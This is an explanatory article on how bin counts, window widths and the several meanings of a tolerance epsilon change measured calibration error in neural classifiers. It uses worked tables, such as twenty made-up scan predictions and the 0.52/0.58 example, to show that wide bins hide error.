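# How the choice of tolerance or bin width changes measured calibration error in neural classifiers, and what to report

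## What is calibration error, and why does measuring it require grouping predictions?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as scans into healthy and diseased. Neural network classifiers usually output a probability with each answer. Calibration is how well those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Among all the cases to which a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.8, the predicted event happens 80% of the time. Calibration error is how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

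*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) dates the idea of calibration to the early 1900s, when meteorologists suggested stating forecasts as probabilities and comparing them with observed frequencies. Neural network researchers began to study it seriously after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an old design with a 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate but overconfident, with average confidence well above its accuracy. Overconfidence matters when a decision depends on the probability, as when a self-driving car uses it to choose whether to rely on its camera or its other sensors.

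Those networks are long out of date, but the number Guo and colleagues used to summarize the mismatch, the expected calibration error (ECE), is still in use. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) calls it the most commonly used measure of calibration. Computing it requires grouping predictions that are close but not equal, and the result depends on how they are grouped.

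### Confidence and true calibration error

Write f(X) for the probability that a classifier gives to some event on a random input X, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The value f(X) is the classifier's *confidence*. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$$

for essentially every prediction it makes. The left side is the true frequency of the event among all inputs, in the whole population, that receive exactly that confidence. *True calibration error* is the average distance between the two sides:

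$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]\,\big|$$

The inner expectation is how often predictions with a given confidence are correct. The outer expectation averages the gap between that frequency and the confidence over all confidence values, weighted by how often the classifier produces each one. If half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are correct 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are correct 60% of the time, its true calibration error is 0.05.

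A network that chooses among a thousand classes outputs a thousand probabilities, so it is less obvious what "the event" should be. The usual approach is to keep only the top answer. Then f(X) is the largest probability, Y is 1 if the top answer is correct, and the problem is yes-or-no again. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, call this top-label calibration and illustrate what it leaves out with a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something from a long list of other conditions. Top-label calibration checks only the 50%, so it ignores the 10% chance of aggressive cancer. Two alternatives are to check each class separately, which gives a thousand yes-or-no problems, or to require the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating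 Expected Calibration Errors*, say this last, strictest version is almost never used because it is too hard to compute.

A low calibration error does not make a classifier good. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives dogs and cats the same score.

The formula above averages absolute gaps, which makes it the L1 version. The L2 version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses the L2 version in its experiments for that reason. The maximum version takes the largest gap at any confidence value. For any given classifier, the L1 figure is never larger than the L2 figure, which is never larger than the maximum,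 so calibration errors are hard to compare unless each is reported with the version used.

### Why nearby predictions have to be pooled

Suppose a forecaster only announces a 0%, 10%, 20% (and so on) chance of rain. We can then estimate the inner expectation by counting. For the 30% forecast, we take all the days that received it and calculate the fraction on which it rained, which stabilizes with enough days. Early work on calibration assumed a finite set of forecast values like this one.

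A neural network's confidence can be any number between 0 and 1, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) observe in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* that the values from such models are typically all different. Suppose a network gives one photograph a confidence of 0.8137, and no other photograph in the test set has that exact value. The "observed frequency" at 0.8137 is then the outcome for that single photograph, either 1 or 0. The gap between confidence and observed frequency is 0.1863 or 0.8137 whatever the true frequency is, so even a perfectly calibrated network would appear badly calibrated. More data do not help, because each new photograph typically adds another distinct value with only one outcome.

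To estimate the true frequency at 0.8137, we assume it is close to the true frequencies at 0.81 and 0.82, and pool the outcomes. Kumar and colleagues write that estimation is impossible without some smoothness in E[Y | f(X)], and that nobody can verify this smoothness in practice.

Lee and colleagues proved a precise version of the claim. Suppose a statistical test raises a false alarm on calibrated classifiers at most 5% of the time, and we know only that the gap between frequency and confidence varies continuously with confidence. Then, at any sample size, the test's guaranteed chance of catching a classifier whose true error is 0.1 or more is also at most 5%, no better than raising the alarm at random. (The 0.1 is arbitrary, and the proof works for other constants with small changes.) This is because a continuous curve can still swing between overconfidence and underconfidence too rapidly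 for a sample of any given size to resolve. Lee and colleagues think smoothness is reasonable to assume for common neural networks, though their argument relies on a condition about the shape of the classes that they call essentially unverifiable. They expect the assumption may fail badly for decision trees, whose outputs jump.

A similar limit applies to producing calibrated probabilities. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that guaranteeing calibration without assumptions about the data requires some form of binning.

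In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure "testable" if one can estimate it reliably from finite data. True calibration error fails that standard for models with continuous outputs. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) also describes ECE, which it calls the "canonical" metric, as untestable because it requires binning.

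Pooling predictions would change the measured calibration error even with unlimited data, as an example from Rossellini and colleagues shows. An event happens in 75% of cases, and a model always outputs 0.75, so its true calibration error is 0. Suppose the model instead outputs 0.749 when the event happens and 0.751 when it does not. The event is then certain when the output is 0.749 and impossible when it is 0.751, so the true calibration error rises to 0.376. If all predictions between 0.74 and 0.76 are pooled, however, the gap between the average prediction and the event's frequency is 0.0005.

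Both figures are valid. Someone who acts only when the model's output reaches 0.75 would get every case wrong, so 0.376 is the relevant figure for them. For many other users, that measure is far too strict. As Rossellini and colleagues point out, a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one. The pooling width is part of the definition of what is being measured, so a calibration figure reported without it is incomplete.

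### Binned ECE and the reliability diagram

The standard estimate makes two substitutions in the formula for true calibration error, as Roelofs and colleagues lay out. An average over the test set replaces the outer expectation. An average over predictions with similar confidence replaces the inner one, and bins settle which predictions count as similar. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into B bins. Let bin b hold n_b of the n predictions, with mean confidence conf_b and observed frequency freq_b. Then

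$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\big|$$

An empty bin contributes nothing. The L2 version is the square root of the weighted sum of the squared gaps. The maximum version, usually called maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in any bin.

Many authors use "expected calibration error" (ECE) for both the population quantity and its binned estimate from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), for instance, defines ECE by the true probability given the prediction, without bins. Roelofs and colleagues and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) instead use "estimated" for the E in the sample version. It is safest to call the population quantity true calibration error and the sample estimate binned ECE.

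Guo and colleagues note that the observed frequency of correct predictions in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the probability of being correct *given that the confidence lies somewhere in that bin*. That probability can differ from the probability at a particular confidence, such as 0.8137, however many predictions the bin holds. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can offset each other. Narrower bins reduce this offsetting but hold fewer outcomes, whose random scatter pushes the measured error up.

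Two kinds of bins are common. *Equal-width* bins cover equal lengths of the probability scale, so with B = 10 they run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. *Equal-mass* bins hold equal numbers of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse. The choice matters in practice because modern models tend towards high confidence (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*), so most of their predictions fall into the last few equal-width bins.

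A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier would lie on the diagonal, and points below it are bins where the classifier is overconfident. Binned ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the data. The plain diagram does not show those shares, as Guo and colleagues mention, so a point far below the diagonal may represent only a handful of predictions.

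### Twenty predictions, grouped in different ways

Suppose a network estimates the probability of disease from each of twenty made-up scans. For the ten patients who have the disease, its estimates are 0.12, 0.47, 0.56, 0.63, 0.76, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.94. For the ten who do not, they are 0.03, 0.08, 0.17, 0.24, 0.31, 0.38, 0.43, 0.54, 0.69 and 0.72. The table shows the formula applied to these estimates, first with two equal-width bins and then with five.

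| Bins | Interval | Predictions | With disease | Mean confidence | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–0.5 | 9 | 2 | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.026 | 0.0115 |
| 2 | 0.5–1 | 11 | 8 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.036 | 0.0200 |
| | | | | | | **Binned ECE** | **0.0315** |
| 5 | 0–0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| 5 | 0.2–0.4 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.0465 |
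| 5 | 0.4–0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.8–1 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| | | | | | | **Binned ECE** | **0.1415** |

For the same network and the same patients, the measured calibration error is about 3% with two bins and about 14% with five. The network's predictions were too low when they were below 0.2 and too high when they were between 0.2 and 0.4. With two bins, both groups fall in the lower bin, where their errors cancel almost completely. Twenty predictions are far too few to tell which figure is closer to the true error, because even a perfectly calibrated network would show sizeable gaps between predicted and observed rates with only three or four patients in a bin.

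The choice of norm and the way predictions are assigned to bins also change the measured calibration error. With five bins, the L2 error is 0.172 and the maximum error is 0.31; with two bins, they are 0.032 and 0.036. Using five equal-mass bins, with four predictions in each, raises the L1 error from 0.1415 to 0.2055.

The order of averaging also affects the result. Binned ECE averages the confidences in each bin before comparing them with the bin's observed frequency. Roelofs and colleagues describe a variant that compares each confidence with that frequency individually, and its value is never lower than binned ECE. On the twenty scans, the variant gives 0.130 with two bins and 0.152 with five, so here it depends on the number of bins much less than binned ECE does.

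### Where ten and fifteen bins come from

The ten-bin convention goes back to *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014), which defined ECE as a sum over ten bins. The same researchers used ten bins again in the experiments in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), the paper that later authors usually cite. The fifteen-bin convention comes from Guo and colleagues, who adopted ECE, specified bins of equal width and used fifteen in their tables of results.

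## What can a tolerance epsilon mean in a calibration result?

Binned ECE groups predictions by dividing the probability scale into bins in advance. A researcher can instead choose a tolerance, usually written ε, and pool every prediction within ε of the probability p under study. In a calibration paper, "ε = 0.05" may refer to the half-width of this window, the spacing of the probabilities a forecaster may announce, the amount of error the researcher will accept, or a cut-off below which predictions do not count. Several standard definitions use the same ε for two of these.

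### A window around p

Much of this usage comes from the theory of online forecasting. Each day, a forecaster announces a probability of rain and then sees whether it rains. The theory assumes nothing about the weather, and an adversary may even choose it to make the forecaster look bad.

Perchet (2014), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, defines calibration in this setting with a window. Take the first n days and keep those on which the forecast was within ε of p. Let N(p, ε) be the number of such days, mean(p, ε) the average forecast on them, and freq(p, ε) the fraction of them on which it rained. The forecaster is *ε-calibrated* if, for every p,

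$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{N(p,\varepsilon)}{n}\Big(\big|\,\text{mean}(p,\varepsilon)-\text{freq}(p,\varepsilon)\,\big|-\varepsilon\Big)\le 0$$

In any window the forecaster keeps using, the frequency of rain must end up within ε of the average forecast. The factor N(p, ε)/n exempts windows that the forecaster hardly ever uses. The tolerance ε sets both the half-width of the window and the allowed gap between the frequency and the average forecast. This is harmless in the theory, because a fully calibrated forecaster must pass for every ε above zero, so the window and the allowed gap shrink together. It matters when ε is fixed, as it has to be when measuring a real classifier.

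Other definitions relate the window and the allowed gap differently. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) uses ε only for the window in its definition of full calibration. The gap, weighted by the window's share of the days, must shrink to zero for every p and every ε. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan's *EECS 598 : Prediction and Learning* require a frequency within cε of p, where c is an unspecified constant. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) restates a definition by Dean Foster in which the window runs from p − ε/2 to p + ε/2. Here ε is the window's full width, so ε = 0.10 pools the same predictions as Perchet's ε = 0.05, apart from any exactly on the edge.

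### How a window relates to a bin

A window of half-width ε covers as much of the scale as a bin of width w = 2ε. Ten equal-width bins correspond to ε = 0.05, and fifteen to about 0.033.

With ε = 0.05, the window from p − ε to p + ε is as wide as one of ten equal bins, but it groups predictions differently. Bins have fixed edges and do not overlap, so 0.71 and 0.79 share a bin while 0.69 and 0.71 do not. Each window is centred on its own p, so windows around nearby values of p overlap. A prediction of 0.70 therefore belongs to only one bin, but to the window around every p from 0.65 to 0.75.

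Each prediction falls in exactly one bin, so the bins' shares of the predictions add up to 1 and binned ECE can average over them. Overlapping windows count the same prediction many times, so Perchet's definition imposes its condition at every p separately instead of averaging.

Checking every p is demanding, as an example in Perchet's paper shows. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 50% and a figure just under 50% that moves closer to it over time, and it rains on every day with the lower forecast and on no others. The window centred on 0.5 eventually includes both forecasts, and the frequency of rain in it is about one half, as forecast. But the window centred on 0.5 + ε reaches down only to 0.5, so it includes only the days with a forecast of exactly 50%. None of them had rain, so the gap is 0.5 and the forecaster fails.

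One could argue that the window at 0.5 + ε should not count, because no forecast comes near that value. If we count only values that the forecasts approach arbitrarily closely, this forecaster passes. Perchet takes the example as a sign that the concept is "unstable with respect to small variations in definition". Oakes and Dawid used the same contrary weather to prove that no forecaster can be ε-calibrated against every adversary without randomizing.

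### The centre of the window or its mean confidence

Some definitions compare the observed frequency among the cases in the window with p, the centre of the window. Others compare it with the mean confidence of the predictions for those cases, as binned ECE does.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at each of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and that 80, 70 and 60 of them, respectively, are correct. The table shows results for p = 0.74 with three tolerances, each used as a half-width.

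| Tolerance | Predictions in the window | Correct / cases | Frequency | Mean confidence | Gap to p | Gap to mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 60 / 100 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.70, 0.74 | 130 / 200 | 65% | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 | 210 / 300 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

At the narrowest tolerance the window holds only the predictions of exactly 0.74, so the two gaps agree. Widening it to 0.05 brings in the predictions of 0.70, which were correct more often, and the frequency rises from 60% to 65%. The mean confidence falls to 0.72 at the same time. The gap to p shrinks because the frequency has moved towards 0.74. The gap to the mean shrinks faster because the mean has also moved towards the frequency. At 0.10 the underconfident predictions of 0.66 exactly offset the overconfident ones of 0.74, and the gap to the mean vanishes.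 Nothing about the classifier has improved. (Some measures add the width to the error so that widening the window is no longer free.)

The 0.04 left in the last row is the distance from p to the mean confidence, 0.74 − 0.70, not miscalibration. It arises because all the predictions that the wider windows add lie below p. If 66, 70 and 74 predictions in the three groups had been correct, the classifier would have been perfectly calibrated at these values. The widest window would still have shown a gap of 0.04 to p, but the gap to the mean would have been zero.

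Comparing with the centre can also make the error look smaller. A window around 0.71 with a tolerance of 0.04 contains the same 200 cases as the middle row of the table. The gap to the mean is still 0.07, but the gap to the centre falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

Comparing with the centre of the window can therefore give a calibrated classifier a measured error of up to the window's half-width, depending on where its predictions lie. This is why definitions that use the centre include an allowance. Abernethy and colleagues subtract ε/2, which is their half-width. Comparing with the mean prediction needs no allowance and is the better choice for measuring a classifier. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel, however, as the zero in the table shows.

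### The spacing of the allowed forecasts

An interval's centre is also the mean of the forecasts in it if the forecaster may announce only its midpoint. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) use this restriction in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. They divide the probability scale into m intervals of width 2ε, so with ε = 0.05 the allowed forecasts are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95.

Write M_i for the i-th midpoint, N_i for the number of days on which the forecaster announced it, and freq_i for the fraction of those days on which it rained. After T days the calibration error is

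$$\text{CE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{N_i}{T}\,\big|\,M_i-\text{freq}_i\,\big|$$

and Gupta and Ramdas report

$$\varepsilon\text{-CE} = \max(\text{CE}-\varepsilon,\ 0)$$

Subtracting ε removes the error that the grid makes unavoidable. If the chance of rain is 30% every day, a forecaster limited to these values can announce 0.25 or 0.35 and will be off by 0.05 either way. The subtraction also hides differences between calibration errors of ε or less. With ε = 0.05, the ε-CE is zero whether the calibration error is 0 or 0.05. On a coarse grid, ε can be larger than the errors that matter.

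Papers also differ in how ε relates to the spacing between permitted forecasts. Abernethy and colleagues let their forecaster announce multiples of ε, so rounding changes a forecast by at most ε/2, and they allow an error of ε/2. In Foster's original 1999 paper, *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, the forecaster chooses at random between p and p + ε, so ε is again the step between forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas use a step of 2ε. Mannor and Stoltz cover the space of possible forecasts with balls of radius ε, restrict the forecaster to the centres, and allow a total long-run error of ε. Perchet's version for grids needs no separate allowance. It requires that, on the days with a given forecast, the frequency of rain be at least as close to that forecast as to any other permitted one. For forecasts in steps of 10%, it should rain on between 25% and 35% of the "30%"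 days.

A small tolerance can greatly strengthen a forecaster's calibration guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas prove that with single-valued forecasts, the best achievable ε-CE against an adversary after T days shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the forecaster must randomize to achieve it. They also consider a forecaster who names two neighbouring values, in effect "30%, give or take ε", and is scored on whichever is closer to the outcome. This forecaster can keep ε-CE below m/T without randomizing, where m is the number of permitted values. With ε = 0.05, m is 10, so after 1,000 days the error beyond the 0.05 tolerance is at most 0.01.

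### The acceptable gap

In other work, ε is the acceptable amount of calibration error and does not determine which predictions are grouped. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, say that an algorithm achieves ε-calibration when its average calibration error is at most ε. They group only identical forecasts, with no window. This works because their algorithm repeatedly reuses stored forecasts, whereas a neural network rarely repeats a value. In this role, ε affects how long calibration takes. For forecasting rain in d cities at once, they prove that on the order of d^(c/ε) days are enough, where c is a constant, so halving ε squares the bound.

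*Calibration testing* also treats ε as an amount of error, but measures the error differently. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) uses a distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. With probability at least 2/3, the basic test must return "yes" if the distance is zero and "no" if it is at least ε. Either result is acceptable if the distance is between zero and ε.

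Few real classifiers are exactly calibrated, so Hu and colleagues also define a *tolerant* test with two thresholds. It must return "yes" when the distance is at most ε₂ and "no" when it is at least ε₁. The thresholds differ because no finite sample can separate models on either side of a single cutoff. Suppose a model outputs 0.60 for every case. Its distance from calibration is 0.10 if the event happens 50% of the time and 0.05 if it happens 55% of the time. A test with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 must distinguish these situations, which is as hard as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time. Hu and colleagues use this construction to prove that the number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(ε₁ − ε₂)², so halving the gap between the thresholds quadruples that minimum.

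*h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses an acceptable gap, h, for a different purpose, to adjust the probabilities of an already trained classifier. A classifier is h-calibrated if, for every input, each predicted probability is within h of the true probability given that input. This condition is stricter than a bound on true calibration error, which only compares averages over inputs with the same confidence. Nobody can check the condition directly, because the true probability for a single input is not observed.

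Huang and colleagues therefore prove that their condition is equivalent to one about groups, and this version has a separate letter for each job. Let δ be the half-width of a window centred on a, and let ε be the allowed error. Take any set of cases whose predictions fall in the window. The average of their true probabilities must satisfy

$$|\,a-\text{average true probability}\,|\ \le\ \varepsilon+\delta$$

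A prediction can lie up to δ from the centre of its bin without being wrong, so the tolerance includes δ as well as the calibration error ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the average true probability must be within 0.07 of the centre.

The definition applies to "any set of cases" in the window, so overconfident and underconfident predictions cannot cancel out. Suppose the observed frequencies for the 300 predictions in the table are the true ones, and the window is centred on 0.74 with δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.02. The frequency for all the cases together is 0.04 from the centre, within the allowed 0.12. But the 100 predictions of 0.74 are also a set of cases in that window, and their frequency is 0.14 from the centre, so the classifier fails.

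### A cut-off for small probabilities

With a thousand classes, nearly all of the probabilities for an image are tiny. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) suggest including only probabilities above some ε, such as 0.01 or 0.001, so that the score covers more than the top answer without being dominated by these tiny values. The probabilities for an image add up to 1, so at most 99 can exceed 0.01, and a cut-off of 0.01 discards at least 901 of the thousand. It keeps any substantial second and third guesses, which top-label calibration ignores.

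This ε is a cut-off that determines which predictions enter the calculation, and in many-class problems it can change the score considerably. It does not pool neighbouring predictions or disregard any error, so a cut-off of 0.01 is not comparable to a window of 0.01.

### What "calibrated within 0.05" leaves open

For the 300 predictions, the result depends heavily on what epsilon means. The next table sets epsilon to 0.05 under each meaning, again treating the observed frequencies as the true ones.

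| Meaning of 0.05 | Result for the 300 predictions | Calibrated within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of a window around 0.74 | Gap of 0.07 to the mean confidence, 0.09 to the centre | No answer until someone states an allowed gap |
| Half-width and allowed gap together, for every p | Largest gap to the mean confidence is 0.14 | No |
| Half the grid spacing, with 0.05 forgiven | Error of 0.117 after rounding to the grid, 0.067 after the subtraction | No |
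| Allowed average error, grouping identical predictions | Average error of 0.093 | No |
| Allowed distance to calibration | At most 0.027, because changing every prediction to 0.70 would calibrate them | Yes |
| Cut-off for small probabilities | All 300 predictions stay in | No answer |

The "yes" comes from measuring how far the predictions would have to move to be calibrated, which here is not far. The average error of 0.093 measures how wrong the stated probabilities are. Both measures are reasonable, but a reader told only that the classifier is "calibrated within 0.05" cannot tell which one the 0.05 refers to.

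Even with the window centered on 0.74 and the frequency compared with the mean confidence, the result can depend on the window's width. With an allowed gap of 0.05, the classifier fails at half-widths of 0.02 and 0.05 but passes at 0.10. "Calibrated within 0.05" is therefore ambiguous unless the author states the window's width and the allowed gap as separate numbers. Readers can check a claim that includes both, such as "Among predictions within 0.10 of 0.74, the frequency is within 0.05 of the mean confidence."

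## How do wide bins hide calibration error?

As in the example of the twenty scans, predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low can offset each other in a wide bin. This *cancellation* makes the bin look better calibrated than the predictions inside it, and more data do not cure it. (Small samples cause a separate problem, sampling bias, which pushes binned ECE up.)

### Why binning never raises the error

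Suppose the data are unlimited, so that the observed frequency in each bin equals the true one. Write

$$r(p) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=p] - p$$

for the gap at confidence p. It is positive where the classifier is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. True calibration error is the average of |r|. Let P_b be bin b's share of the predictions, and let E_b denote the average over the predictions in that bin. A bin's frequency minus its mean confidence is the average of r over the bin, so binned ECE is the left side of

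$$\sum_b P_b\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_b[r]\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_b P_b\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[|r|\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,|r|$$

The middle step holds by the triangle inequality, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The right side is true calibration error, so binned ECE never exceeds it. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for the L2 version and the other norms using Jensen's inequality, which gives the corresponding bound for squares and other convex functions.

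To calculate how much error a bin hides, let U be its average underconfidence, counting overconfident predictions as zero, and let O be its average overconfidence, counting underconfident ones as zero. The bin should contribute U + O to the total but contributes |U − O|, so it hides twice the smaller of the two. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, U is zero, and a single bin covering the whole scale gives the exact L1 error.

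*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an estimator that fits a curve to the true frequencies instead of using bins. For the L1 error, a badly fitted curve worsens the estimate only at predictions where the curve and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the confidence.

Binning hides L2 calibration error more easily than L1 error, because gaps of different sizes within a bin lower the L2 figure even when they have the same sign. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are 0.02 too high and the other half are 0.10 too high. The L1 error is 0.06 with or without binning, but binning lowers the L2 error from 0.072 to 0.06.

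### Splitting a bin and adding bins are different things

If we split a bin in two, the signed gap in the original bin is the weighted average of the signed gaps in its parts. By the triangle inequality, the two parts together contribute at least as much to binned ECE as the original bin did. Splitting a bin can therefore only raise binned ECE or leave it unchanged.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes a model's binned error as the true error of a coarser model, one that replaces every prediction with the mean of its bin. Merging bins makes that model coarser. With a single bin, it always outputs the average confidence, so its calibration error is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that this difference can be zero for a miscalibrated predictor. No binning can give a lower error than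 the single bin, since every set of bins splits that bin and splitting cannot reduce the measured error.

With unlimited data, repeatedly splitting the bins until their widths shrink to zero raises the measured calibration error to its true value, but no higher. Some errors still cancel among predictions with identical confidence. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.7 to two equally large groups of patients whose real risks are 0.9 and 0.5. Its true calibration error is zero, so no bin width will reveal the problem. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) gives this kind of cancellation as a reason not to treat a low ECE as evidence about any individual case.

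Going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 splits every bin in half, so the measured calibration error cannot fall. Going from 10 to 15 moves some of the edges, so that guarantee no longer holds. Between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, ten bins have an edge at 0.7, while fifteen have edges at about 0.667 and 0.733.

Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions at 0.69, where the true frequency is 0.79, and half at 0.71, where it is 0.61. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, and binned ECE is 0.10. With fifteen, they share a bin whose mean confidence and true frequency are both 0.70, so binned ECE is zero. With twenty, they are separate again, and binned ECE returns to 0.10. Moving from ten bins to fifteen can therefore hide calibration error, even though the bins are narrower.

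### Two classifiers that the usual bins disagree about

Nixon and colleagues use a short code example to show how much calibration error can cancel out within a bin. In it, a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. The 450 with a confidence of 0.52 are all wrong, and the other 550, with a confidence of 0.58, are all right.

With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean confidence is

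$$\frac{450\times 0.52 + 550\times 0.58}{1000} = \frac{234+319}{1000} = 0.553$$

and the observed frequency is 550/1000 = 0.55. Binned ECE is 0.003, which most researchers would call excellent.

Fifteen bins have an edge at 8/15, or about 0.533, which separates the two groups. The gap is 0.52 in the lower bin (confidence 0.52, frequency 0) and 0.42 in the upper one (confidence 0.58, frequency 1). Then

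$$\text{binned ECE} = 0.45\times 0.52 + 0.55\times 0.42 = 0.234+0.231 = 0.465$$

Twenty bins have an edge at 0.55 and give 0.465 too. Grouping only identical predictions gives the same error, so finer bins would not increase it. The error is also not due to a small sample, because 450 failures in 450 attempts would be almost impossible if each attempt had a 52% chance of success.

| Equal-width bins | Bin holding 0.52 | Bin holding 0.58 | Binned ECE |
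|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.444–0.556 | 0.556–0.667 | 0.465 |
| 10 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.003 |
| 11 | 0.455–0.545 | 0.545–0.636 | 0.465 |
| 12 | 0.5–0.583 | 0.5–0.583 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.467–0.533 | 0.533–0.6 | 0.465 |
| 20 | 0.5–0.55 | 0.55–0.6 | 0.465 |

The measured calibration error falls from 0.465 to 0.003 when the number of bins goes from 9 to 10, and again when it goes from 11 to 12. From 13 bins upwards, the groups never share a bin. Nixon and colleagues note that cancellation may not always reduce a very badly calibrated model's measured error to zero. They worry that when one model scores slightly better than another on fixed bins, it is hard to tell whether it is better calibrated or its errors merely cancel more.

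*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler case. Half of all inputs have the label 0 and half have the label 1. A predictor outputs 1/2 − δ for the first half and 1/2 + δ for the second, where δ is tiny. The true frequency of label 1 is 0 at the first output and 1 at the second, so the true calibration error is 1/2 − δ.

An even number of equal-width bins has an edge at exactly 1/2, which separates the two outputs, so binned ECE is correctly 1/2 − δ. With an odd number of bins, 1/2 is the midpoint of the central bin. If both outputs fall in that bin, the mean confidence and the frequency are both 1/2, and binned ECE is zero. An odd number of bins separates the outputs only when the central bin is narrower than the distance between them, which takes more than 1/(2δ) bins, or more than 500 for δ = 0.001.

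Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues ran this predictor on 1,000 samples with δ slightly above 0.0001 (*How Flawed Is ECE?*, 2024). As they varied the number of bins between 1 and 100, the measured error jumped repeatedly between about 0 and about 1/2.

The two conventional choices, ten and fifteen bins, hide error in different examples. Ten bins hide nearly all of the error in Nixon and colleagues' classifier but none of it in the two-point predictor, while fifteen bins do the reverse.

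For the two-point predictor, the measured error of zero may be the more useful figure, because many users would treat 0.499 and 0.501 as the same forecast, as they would Rossellini and colleagues' outputs of 0.749 and 0.751. The 450/550 classifier's error is harder to dismiss, because the difference between 52% and 58% confidence could matter to a user, and all of its wrong answers are at one of those two levels.

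### An error that hides from any fixed set of bins

Kumar and colleagues prove that any finite set of bins, whatever their widths, can hide a large calibration error. Suppose a model's output varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, and no two inputs get the same output. Then for any such set of bins, there is some population of cases on which the binned error is exactly 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The result holds for both the L1 and L2 versions of the error.

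The construction is easy to follow with ten equal-width bins:

1. Choose the inputs so that the model's predictions spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. They fall in two bins, half of them between 0.49 and 0.50 and half between 0.50 and 0.51.
2. In the lower bin the mean confidence is 0.495. Let the event always happen for the lowest 49.5% of the predictions in that bin and never for the rest. The frequency in the bin is then 0.495, and the gap is zero.
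3. Do the same in the upper bin, where the mean is 0.505: the event always happens for the lowest 50.5% and never for the rest. This gap is zero too.

Binned ECE is therefore zero, even though each prediction is off by at least 0.49. The predictions are all close to 1/2, while the true frequency at each confidence is either 0 or 1. As confidence rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the true frequency goes from 1 to 0, back to 1 and back to 0.

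The measured calibration error on this population is also zero with 15 or 20 bins. With 200 bins, each 0.005 wide, it is almost 0.5, because an edge falls close to every jump. But one can repeat the construction for those 200 bins and get a faster pattern whose error they miss. With unlimited data, some set of bins would detect any given classifier's calibration error. This is consistent with the theorem, because its worst case is constructed after the bins are fixed.

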